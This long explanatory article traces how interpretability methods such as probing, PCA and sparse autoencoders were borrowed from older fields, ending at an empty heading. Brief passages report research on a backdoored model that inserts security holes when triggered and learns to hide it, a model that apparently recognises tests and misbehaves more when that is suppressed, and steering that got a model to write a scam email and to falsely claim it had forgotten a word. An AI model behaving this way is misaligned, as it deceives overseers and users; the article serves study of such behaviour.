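# How AI safety research rediscovers and repurposes older machine learning methods

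## What it means to rediscover or repurpose a method

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. One of its main branches is interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside a trained model. Many of the methods in use are older than the field. Statisticians, neuroscientists, signal-processing engineers and computational linguists devised them for other purposes, in one case more than a century ago, and safety researchers later borrowed, adapted or independently rediscovered them.

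People who work on language models disagree about how much rediscovery matters. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) collects public complaints from language researchers that newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. One joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a simple classifier on a network's internal numbers. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the same criticism. The usual reply is that nobody had made the old ideas work on models with billions of parameters, and that doing so is real progress. Judging between these views requires clear terms and care about what a publication record can prove.

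### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1, the activation is 0.8. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. A modern language model has billions of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

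Most language models today are transformers. In a transformer, each word or piece of a word has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability for safety, describes the list at any layer as the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. A researcher can therefore stop the calculation at any layer and read off one vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Statistical methods can treat that vector as a data point, which largely explains why old methods transfer so easily. They were made for tables of numbers, and a network can produce as many of these tables as a researcher needs.

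A vector also has a direction. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide for general readers, takes an imaginary network with three neurons and averages its activations over many texts about cats. The result is (0.8, 0, 0.35), which might serve as a "cat direction". Projecting a new activation onto this direction measures how far it points that way. To compute the projection, one multiplies the matching entries, adds the products, and divides by the length of the cat direction, which is √(0.8² + 0² + 0.35²), or about 0.87.

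Suppose a new sentence produces the activation (0.6, 0.9, 0.4). Its projection onto the cat direction is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35) / 0.87, or about 0.71. A second sentence produces (0.1, 0.9, 0) and scores about 0.09. The first sentence appears to be about cats and the second does not. The middle neuron is equally active for both, but it doesn't affect either score because the cat direction has a zero there.

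A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is about cats". Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the network's activations rather than as a single neuron, because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction, the projection onto that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards that concept. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list features that do not fit it.

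### What safety researchers want from the tools

Safety researchers first want to find goals or deception that a model's outputs do not reveal. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, often made the model better at concealing it. Later work found that a linear probe, which does little more than project activations onto a learned direction and apply a cut-off, could tell whether the trigger was active. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. This is impressive for such a simple tool, but the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for, and detecting the trigger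 did not remove it.

Probes have since become part of routine safety testing. According to *The Story So Far*, Anthropic built one to check whether its model Claude Mythos Preview represented a situation as a test. The probe was positive 8 to 17% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with a positive reading, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, which suggests that the original tests had made the model look a little better than it was.

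Safety researchers also want to trace a behaviour back to the training data that produced it. They use influence functions, a method from statistics, to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. A third aim is to train models to do what people want, usually by having people compare pairs of outputs and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer.

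A new purpose can also change what counts as success. A linguist who trains a probe wants to learn whether a network represents grammar, and an occasional false reading does little harm. A safety team may want to rely on the same probe before releasing a model to millions of people. Barez and colleagues remark that many interpretability studies rest on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. So a method with decades of good results can still have no track record in the job that safety researchers now give it.

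### Rediscovery, repurposing, renaming and continuation

Repurposing means knowingly applying an existing method to a new problem. An early example is the use of principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique that finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most, to study neural networks. Karl Pearson published the idea behind PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied it to the internal states of a small neural network, a new use for the technique, and tracked how those states changed as the network processed a sentence word by word. Barez and colleagues also classify the sparse autoencoder, a popular recent tool for extracting features, as repurposing because it builds directly on decades of earlier work.

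Rediscovery means arriving at a known method or result without knowing of the earlier work. Sociologists of science have seen some value in it. Merton (1963), writing about discoveries that several people make independently, said that the point was not "to ask who said it first". *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Robert Merton's work, reports that he thought independent discovery helps to confirm that a result is true and makes prompt acceptance more likely. Both benefits depend on somebody noticing that the two results are the same.

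Renaming means giving a new name to an idea that already has one, which can leave researchers unaware of work published under the other name. Probing was well established before anyone spoke of "mechanistic interpretability", the name that researchers close to AI safety popularised for explaining a network by its internal computations. Yet *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that people now often class probing as a mechanistic method. A student who searches under the newer name may never reach the older papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their language model reading with work from 2021 or 2022, several years after linguists began publishing on the same questions.

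Much of what looks like reuse is continuation, in which researchers who know the earlier work on a problem take the next step. In 2019, for example, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of probing classifiers to pick out individual neurons. Because probing classifiers were already current in their field, this was an extension of the method rather than a rediscovery.

Whether a method counts as new or rediscovered can depend on which literature one compares it with. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image models, to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach "crucial and novel" within computer vision. They argue that when the same programme moved to language models, it directly continued what language researchers were already doing,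 although the two groups had little contact.

### What the record can and cannot show

Three kinds of evidence help to classify a case: whether the new paper cites the earlier work, what its authors have said in print or in public discussion about what they knew at the time, and whether the new version does something the old one could not. The new version might, for example, run on a far larger model or support a causal claim where the old one gave only correlations. A paper that cites its predecessor and applies the method to a new problem is repurposing it. If the paper does not cite the predecessor and its authors say they learned of it afterwards, the case is a rediscovery. A new version may improve on the original or add nothing, whether or not its authors knew of the earlier work.

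Sometimes researchers credit a method to earlier work but don't trace it back far enough. One example is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Readers of the guide knew they were using an existing method but had the wrong source for it.

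A missing citation is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it looks. In 2022 a group of safety researchers announced causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of a network by swapping activations, without citing closely related work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. When a reader raised this, one of the developers answered that the team had known that work well, thought its own method importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. Anyone who saw only the reference list would have thought the team had rediscovered the method. Researchers in other fields also leave out influences. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) examined the content of articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, and found that most of the influences on them went uncited.

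A long silence after publication is no safer as a sign of delay. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that went almost unnoticed for years and then became popular. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real count fell below the line:

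B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper with yearly counts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 follows the line exactly and scores 0. One with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 scores 6.

Pearson's 1901 paper on PCA scores 3,978, the sixth highest of all, and by this measure it "awoke" in 2002. But Hotelling was developing the method in 1933, and Elman was running it on a neural network in 1991. Users of a standard technique often cite a textbook, or nobody, so a method can be in use while the original paper goes uncited. A method can also go unused because people lack the machines to run it, which is not neglect in any useful sense. According to a passing remark in *A multi-division convolutional neural network-based plant identification system*, PCA saw little use until computers were widespread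 because the calculations were so laborious.

Chance also plays a part, though how large a part is debatable. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who cite at random, and one paper in the simulation still goes unnoticed for ten years before it is heavily cited. Ke and colleagues reshuffled the real citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time. No paper in the reshuffled data scored above 30 for delayed recognition, whereas one real paper from 1951 scores 1,722. Luck may therefore explain modest delays, but it probably doesn't explain extreme ones. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, so late recognition tends to come when another field finds a use for the work.

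Four questions apply to each of the methods that safety researchers have taken over or reinvented:

1. What did the older method do?
2. What did the new use change?
3. What earlier knowledge was missing?
4. What did its absence cost?

Papers on the old and new versions of a method usually show what the old method did and what changed. Showing what knowledge the later researchers lacked requires their own testimony, or at least a mistake that the older literature would have prevented. It is hardest to show that this lack of knowledge slowed research. That requires evidence that a researcher didn't know the method, had computers able to run it, and spent time on a problem it would have solved.

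## Sparse coding: from images to language-model activations

Sparse coding represents each item in a data set as the sum of a few building blocks chosen from a large set. Neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond as they do. Since 2022, safety researchers have used it to break a language model's activations into features, usually with a small network called a sparse autoencoder. The mathematical problem has hardly changed, so this case is a fair test of the criticism that AI safety research reinvents known methods.

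### The objective

Let x be a vector, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small image, or one layer's activations for one word. A dictionary D is a set of vectors of the same length as x, which researchers call atoms. A code z contains one number, a coefficient, for each atom. Multiplying every atom by its coefficient and adding up the results gives Dz, a reconstruction of x. Sparse coding means finding a dictionary, and a code for each data point, that make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

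‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and the matching entries of the reconstruction. The second term is a penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, weighted by λ. Raising λ gives codes with fewer non-zero coefficients and less accurate reconstructions.

Take three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let x be (1.2, 1.6). One code uses the first two atoms, with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6. Another uses only the third, with a coefficient of 2. Both reconstruct x exactly, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty. The penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is lower for the one-atom code (2) than for the two-atom code (2.8), so sparse coding selects the one-atom code.

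Penalising the squares of the coefficients would not have this effect. Both codes would then have a penalty of 4, while a blend of them, with coefficients 0.6, 0.8 and 1, would have a penalty of only 2. The code with the lowest penalty would use all three atoms.

However, the absolute-value penalty also makes nonzero coefficients too small. If λ is 0.2, the best coefficient for the third atom is 1.9 rather than 2, because the squared error rises by only 0.01 while the penalty falls by 0.02. This effect, called shrinkage, reappeared as a practical problem when researchers applied the method to language models.

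The atoms also need a limit on their length. Without one, doubling the third atom to (1.2, 1.6) and halving its coefficient would give the same reconstruction for half the penalty. *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2016) uses the common rule that no atom may be longer than 1.

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is "overcomplete". In the example, the first two atoms are enough to build any point in the plane. Adding the third allows a sparser code for points that lie in its direction.

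### Alternating between codes and atoms

A researcher usually starts with only the data. The standard procedure begins with random atoms, holds them fixed and finds a code for each data point. It then holds the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. It repeats these two steps until the atoms stop changing much.

Finding the codes is hard because with 1,000 atoms there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten, and no known method is both fast and certain to find the smallest set that works. Engineers therefore used approximations. Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang described in 1993, picks one atom at a time, scoring each by projecting x onto it. In the example the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the method picks the third atom and subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from x, which leaves nothing. If there were a remainder, the method would repeat these steps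 on it. A second approach, basis pursuit, minimises the sum of absolute values, as in the objective above.

### From the visual cortex to image repair

Many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to an edge or bar with a particular position, angle and approximate width. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether such cells might simply be a good way to describe natural scenes with little neural activity.

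They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and learned 192 atoms, starting from random ones. They solved for the coefficients of each patch and adjusted the atoms after every 100 patches. After about 4,000 adjustments, most atoms looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. Principal component analysis gave patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them didn't resemble the receptive field of any known cell.

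Edges emerged from the photographs once the code had to be both accurate and sparse, even though the objective did not specify them. This later made the method attractive to people who did not know what to look for inside a network. The atoms matched real cells only roughly, however. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for real cells, and the model did not explain why some cells respond only to movement in one direction.

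Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images, each built from a few known components, and confirmed that it found those components. Later researchers repeated this kind of check many times. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), examined dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, the kind that most work on language models now uses.

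Engineers had more practical aims. An image that takes few numbers to describe is easy to compress, and a good dictionary can help fill in damaged parts. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) sped up dictionary learning by updating one atom at a time. For each atom, the algorithm takes all the examples that use it and computes the error that would remain without it. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the single direction that best accounts for this error. That direction becomes the new atom, and the same calculation supplies its new coefficients.

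Aharon and colleagues tested K-SVD on artificial signals, each made from three of 50 known atoms, and counted how many atoms it recovered. They also learned 441 atoms from 11,000 patches of face photographs and used them to restore deleted pixels. They recommended replacing any rarely used atom with the example that the dictionary currently represents worst.

### Words and their contexts

Language researchers began using sparse coding in the 2010s to interpret word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of perhaps 300 numbers, which a program learns from the contexts where the word appears. Embeddings work well, but a person usually can't tell what a high value in, say, the 47th position means.

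In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues turned word embeddings of 300 numbers into codes of 3,000, more than 90% of them zeros. To test whether people could recognize a meaning in each position, they showed judges five words, four of which scored highly on the same position, and asked for the odd one out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the answer is "identity". Three judges were right 57% of the time with the original embeddings and 71% with the sparse codes, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The sparse codes also did better on most of the language tasks they tried.

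Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used a similar approach in 2018 to separate the senses of ambiguous words. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with the embedding of "apple", which is 0.16 times a "fruit" atom plus 0.22 times a "mobile and IT" atom, plus several others.

Yun and colleagues then moved from fixed embeddings to a transformer, where the vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. They learned one dictionary for the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found the codes with an iterative algorithm called FISTA. One atom came to represent "left" in the sense of "departed". By the fourth layer, a simple classifier using only this atom's coefficient scored 96.5 out of 100 at telling whether "left" was a verb, compared with 96.3 for a copy of BERT with extra training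 for the task.

That example involves only one word and an easy distinction, but Yun and colleagues also found atoms they had not expected, including one for a measurement followed by its conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". Researchers can use a probe to test only for properties they have already thought of, and Yun and colleagues presented dictionary learning as a way around this limit.

### A single pass instead of a search

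FISTA and matching pursuit both run a new search for every vector. A sparse autoencoder uses a fixed formula instead:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a matrix of weights, b and c are lists of offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. This half of the network is the encoder, and the other half, the decoder, computes Dz + b, so its weights D are the dictionary. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together to minimise the same objective as before, the squared error plus the absolute-value penalty. After training, the encoder finds a code with one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU.

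Using an encoder makes the code less accurate. Suppose an encoder scores the three atoms of the earlier example at 1.2, 1.6 and 2, subtracts 1.6 from each and sets negative results to zero. The resulting code, (0, 0, 0.4), picks out the right atom, but the coefficient should be 2. Training reduces errors of this kind, but one formula for all inputs can't match the accuracy of a careful search on each.

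In *SPINE* (2017), an early application to language, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of 15,000 common words, crediting the design to 2011 work by Andrew Ng. They chose a neural network because they expected it to be more flexible, not because of scale, since Faruqui and colleagues had already handled vocabularies of that size by search. They tried the absolute-value penalty but dropped it, because a penalty strong enough to produce coherent groups of words made the reconstructions poor. They replaced it with two terms of their own, one of which pushed every coefficient towards either 0 or 1.

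With language-model activations, scale became the main reason to avoid a separate search for each vector. A model produces a new vector at every layer for every word it reads, and some features appear only once in many thousands of words, so training requires many vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders on 8 billion vectors. If a search took 100 steps per vector, coding that data set once would take 800 billion steps. Barez and colleagues also say that conventional dictionary learning does not scale to modern language models because of the computation these searches require.

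### Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022 to 2024

The immediate prompt was *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. It set out the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, and suggested dictionary learning as a way to separate them.

Later that year Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried the simplest version they could. They started with a known set of directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made artificial activations by adding up a few directions at a time. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together, as the team expected of real features. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and compared each true direction with the closest learned atom.

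The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely across a nearly tenfold range of penalties, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. Results on a small language model looked different enough from those on artificial data that Conjecture's researchers wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions. They published early so that others could build on the work.

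Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of small open models with up to 410 million parameters, and described the results in a series of interim reports and then a paper in September 2023. To avoid relying on their own impressions of the features, they had a language model describe each one and then checked how well the description predicted when the feature was active. By this measure, the features were much easier to interpret than single neurons.

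In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the part they analyzed. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and 98% of those where it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages other than English. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a nearly identical feature.

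This is good evidence that at least some features are more than artefacts of the autoencoder, since training the dictionary didn't use the model's predictions. However, Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature and a few others because these were easy to analyse. They also looked for a single numerical measure of dictionary quality but didn't find a satisfactory one.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They first trained many autoencoders of different sizes, found that the objective improved predictably with more computing power, and used this trend to choose settings for the largest runs. The three final dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active at once on average, and together these active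 features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to flattery, secrecy or security holes in code. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million words and word pieces, leaving about 12 million that were. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that doing so with this method would take more computing power than training the model had.

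### Repurposing, with some lessons relearned

Safety researchers cited earlier work on sparse coding, so the record does not show wholesale reinvention. Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper. Bricken and colleagues write of their own equation that "this decomposition is not new", and they discuss the work on word embeddings and on BERT. Templeton and colleagues trace the whole line of research back to Olshausen and Field. Olshausen also co-wrote the BERT paper and commented on a draft of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

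Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report that they first tried several standard dictionary-learning methods and had serious trouble with overfitting, where a method fits quirks of its training data. They then settled on the sparse autoencoder, which they call a "weak" algorithm.

One reason was the compute a thorough search would need, and the other was that such a search might be too strong and recover features from the activations that the model itself can't access. A transformer layer also works by multiplying by weights and cutting off low values, so an encoder of the same kind should find roughly what the next layer can find. The argument is sensible, but Bricken and colleagues mention the overfitting only in passing. Their account doesn't show how well a carefully tuned older algorithm would have done, and later researchers returned to the question with encoders based on matching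 pursuit.

Some details do look like rediscovery. The researchers at Conjecture were slightly surprised that their autoencoder found the true directions rather than some other set that reconstructed the data equally well. Olshausen and Field's method had passed a similar test in 1996, as had Aharon and colleagues' in 2006. The surprise was reasonable, because the older methods searched for the coefficients of each input while the autoencoder computed them in a single pass, and the team pointed to a mathematical proof of a related result. Reading the older papers would have prepared them for what they found, but they would probably have run the experiment anyway.

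The remedies for idle atoms match more closely. Bricken and colleagues found that some features stopped responding to any input during training, so they periodically reset each of these to match an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. K-SVD had been published with nearly the same advice 17 years earlier. Bricken and colleagues do not mention K-SVD where they describe the procedure, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they worked it out independently.

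The researchers did know about shrinkage and used the absolute-value penalty anyway. Templeton and colleagues call the problem well known and believe it significantly harmed their results. Newer encoders such as TopK and JumpReLU, which control sparsity in other ways, were developed partly in response to it.

The difference in scale between the old and new work is very large:

| Work | Data | Numbers per vector | Atoms | Training examples |
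|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field | Patches of nature photographs | 256 | 192 | About 400,000 |
| Aharon and colleagues | Patches of face photographs | 64 | 441 | 11,000 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Word embeddings | 300 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Activations of a one-layer transformer | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion |

This scale creates problems that the older literature had little reason to address. Bricken and colleagues calculate that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, applied to a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, more than many language models have.

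Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer, so the data were less novel than they may seem. According to Bricken and colleagues, however, that dictionary had fewer atoms than the vectors had dimensions, so it could not have separated more features than dimensions. Templeton and colleagues observe that the role of neurons had reversed since 1996, when Olshausen and Field treated images as the data and used the atoms as a model of neurons. In the newer work, the neurons' activity is the data, and the atoms are features that might explain it.

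Engineers had used atoms to compress and repair images, and language researchers had used them to make embeddings readable. The largest change came when Templeton and colleagues used them to alter a model's behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money. When the researchers set a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote one. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, it revealed the word and replied that it could not forget.

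Templeton and colleagues also asked whether they needed a dictionary for this. For a few concepts, they computed a direction by subtracting the activations for one set of examples from those for another, using the same examples that had helped them find the feature. They could not interpret these directions, and in most cases adding them to the activations did not change the model's behaviour as intended. But they computed each direction from only a handful of examples, and sparse autoencoders compared less well with simple methods in later tests with more data.

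## k-sparse autoencoders and other older encoders

The first sparse autoencoders for language models found many sensible features but understated how strongly each one was present. Statisticians described this effect, called shrinkage, in the 1990s, and machine learning researchers had published ways to avoid it by 2014. Safety researchers adopted several of these methods in 2024, and in 2025 interpretability researchers returned to a search algorithm from 1993.

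### Two causes of shrinkage

In the earlier example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a ReLU encoder that subtracted 1.6 from the scores 1.2, 1.6 and 2 picked the right atom but returned 0.4 instead of 2. A trained encoder has a separate offset for each atom, but this helps only partly, because the offset that keeps an atom at zero when it is absent from the input also lowers its coefficient when it is present. The absolute-value penalty shrinks the coefficients further.

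Keeping only the largest score and setting the others to zero returns exactly 2. A hard threshold of 1.8, which sets lower scores to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged, gives the same result.

In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed that autoencoders for images tend to learn large negative offsets. They attributed this to the two roles of each unit's output, which selects which atoms take part in the reconstruction and also sets their coefficients. To fix the problem, they used a hard threshold, usually 1, and left scores above it unchanged. They needed no penalty and trained on squared error alone. They wanted to classify small photographs, and they removed the threshold after training.

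### Keeping the k largest scores

Two months before that paper, Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, had published the other remedy. They wanted to know whether sparsity by itself, without the added noise and penalties of rival methods, was enough to learn good features. For each input, training goes as follows:

1. Compute a score for every atom, using the dictionary itself as the encoder's weights.
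2. Keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input from the k atoms that remain.
4. Adjust the weights of those k atoms to reduce the squared error.

Makhzani and Frey then gave the codes to a simple classifier. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and k = 25, its error rate was 1.35%, compared with 1.60% for the best rival method and 7.20% for raw pixels. It worked slightly better when the codes used for classification kept more scores than those used in training, in this case three times as many. They also pointed out that the method needs only matrix multiplication and sorting, so it can handle problems too large for conventional sparse coding.

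When k is small, a few atoms are selected for many inputs early in training. Only selected atoms get adjusted, so the same ones keep being selected and the others never become active. To avoid this, Makhzani and Frey started with k = 100, large enough that nearly every atom is selected for some inputs, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models under the name TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens (words and word pieces). Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the atoms in their tests went dead, which they defined as not activating over 10 million tokens.

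"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used two remedies for dead atoms, the dictionary entries that had stopped activating. First, it initialized the encoder's weights as a copy of the dictionary, whereas Makhzani and Frey had kept the two equal throughout training. Second, it added a small term to the objective that trained the 512 or so dead atoms with the highest scores to reconstruct the error left after each reconstruction. This second remedy increased computation by about 10%. At the end of training, only 7% of the atoms in the largest dictionary were dead.

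For a given number of active atoms, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than a ReLU encoder with a penalty, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues also generated a simple text pattern for each feature to predict where it would be active. The share of active places correctly predicted was over 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for ReLU features, with only slightly more false alarms.

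To test for shrinkage directly, they kept each encoder's choice of atoms and recalculated the best coefficients. They credit this step to K-SVD and other older algorithms. On average, it raised the ReLU coefficients but not the TopK ones. But it closed only part of the gap in accuracy, so TopK must also have chosen better atoms or learned a better dictionary.

These gains are over a weak baseline. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

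They also borrowed the idea of a progressive code from image compression. In a progressive code such as JPEG 2000, the first part of a file gives a rough picture and the rest sharpens it. A sparse code would have this property if adding atoms from largest to smallest kept improving the reconstruction. With TopK codes, reconstruction improved only up to about the k used in training, then got worse. Training for two values of k at once, such as k and 4k, largely fixed this but made reconstruction slightly less accurate at k itself.

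### Gates and thresholds

Two months before the OpenAI paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the gated encoder in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). It uses one calculation to determine which atoms are active and another to estimate their coefficients, and it applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. The two calculations share most of their weights, so the encoder is hardly larger than one without the gate.

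On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated encoders needed about half as many active features as standard autoencoders for comparable accuracy. A training step for a gated encoder can take 50% more computing power, so the team gave the standard autoencoders 50% more atoms to make the comparison fair. In another test, the team corrected only the scale and offset of a standard autoencoder's coefficients. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gated encoders' improvement. The penalty had evidently distorted the directions of the atoms too, which rescaling the coefficients could not repair.

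K-SVD separates the same two decisions, choosing which atoms each example uses before recalculating their coefficients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note the parallel, and their acknowledgements thank Romeo Valentin for conversations about K-SVD that "inspired part of our work". This is unusually direct evidence of how an old idea influenced a new paper. Their discussion of related work does not mention Konda and colleagues, who had made the same separation in an autoencoder ten years earlier.

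The hard threshold came back under the name JumpReLU, which comes from computer security. In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) wanted to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a mistake. They replaced ReLU in trained networks with a function that also sets small positive values to zero, hoping to block the disturbance before it spread. In one network that had already been trained to resist attacks, accuracy under a common attack rose from 60% to 70%, though the attacker did not know about the threshold.

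*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024) used the same function in a sparse autoencoder. Erichson and colleagues had chosen one threshold by hand after training, while the autoencoder had to learn a separate threshold for each of about 131,000 atoms. Ordinary training can't do this, because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the code for a given input. It does have an effect when averaged over many inputs, because some scores always lie close to the threshold. The team estimated this average effect from the scores in a narrow band around the threshold, using kernel density estimation, a statistical technique from the 1960s.

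Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the JumpReLU encoder by penalising the number of active atoms directly instead of the size of the coefficients. At the same sparsity, it reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, more accurately than the gated encoder and as accurately as TopK or slightly more so. People who rated the features without knowing their source found all three kinds about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the result a "mild improvement".

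The function now has at least three names. Konda and colleagues called it TRec in 2014, Erichson and colleagues called it JumpReLU in 2019, and Glen Taggart, who tried it in sparse autoencoders in 2024, called it ProLU. The renaming did little lasting harm. Gao and colleagues list the three names together, and *Jumping Ahead* credits TRec as the earlier version.

### The return of matching pursuit

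TopK and threshold encoders score all the atoms at once, which leads to errors when atoms overlap. Suppose the encoder weights are the atoms themselves and x is (1.6, 1.3). The three atoms then score 1.6, 1.3 and 2, so TopK with k = 2 keeps the third atom at 2 and the first at 1.6. The reconstruction is (2.8, 1.6), which is much longer than x because the two atoms point partly the same way and the encoder counts the shared part twice.

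Matching pursuit first selects the third atom with a coefficient of 2 and subtracts it from x, which leaves (0.4, −0.3). It scores the atoms again on this remainder and adds the first atom with a coefficient of 0.4. The reconstruction is now (1.6, 1.6), much closer to x. Training would reduce TopK's error by changing the encoder's weights, but TopK encodes in a single pass, so it can't score the atoms again on a remainder.

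*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds matching pursuit into the encoder and explicitly credits Mallat and Zhang, who introduced the procedure in 1993. The original algorithm worked with a given dictionary, whereas the new encoder is part of an autoencoder that learns one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that this encoder recovered hierarchically arranged features that standard sparse autoencoders missed. The encoder can also use more atoms for some inputs than for others. But its steps have to run one after another, and it never revisits a bad early choice.

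### The amortisation gap

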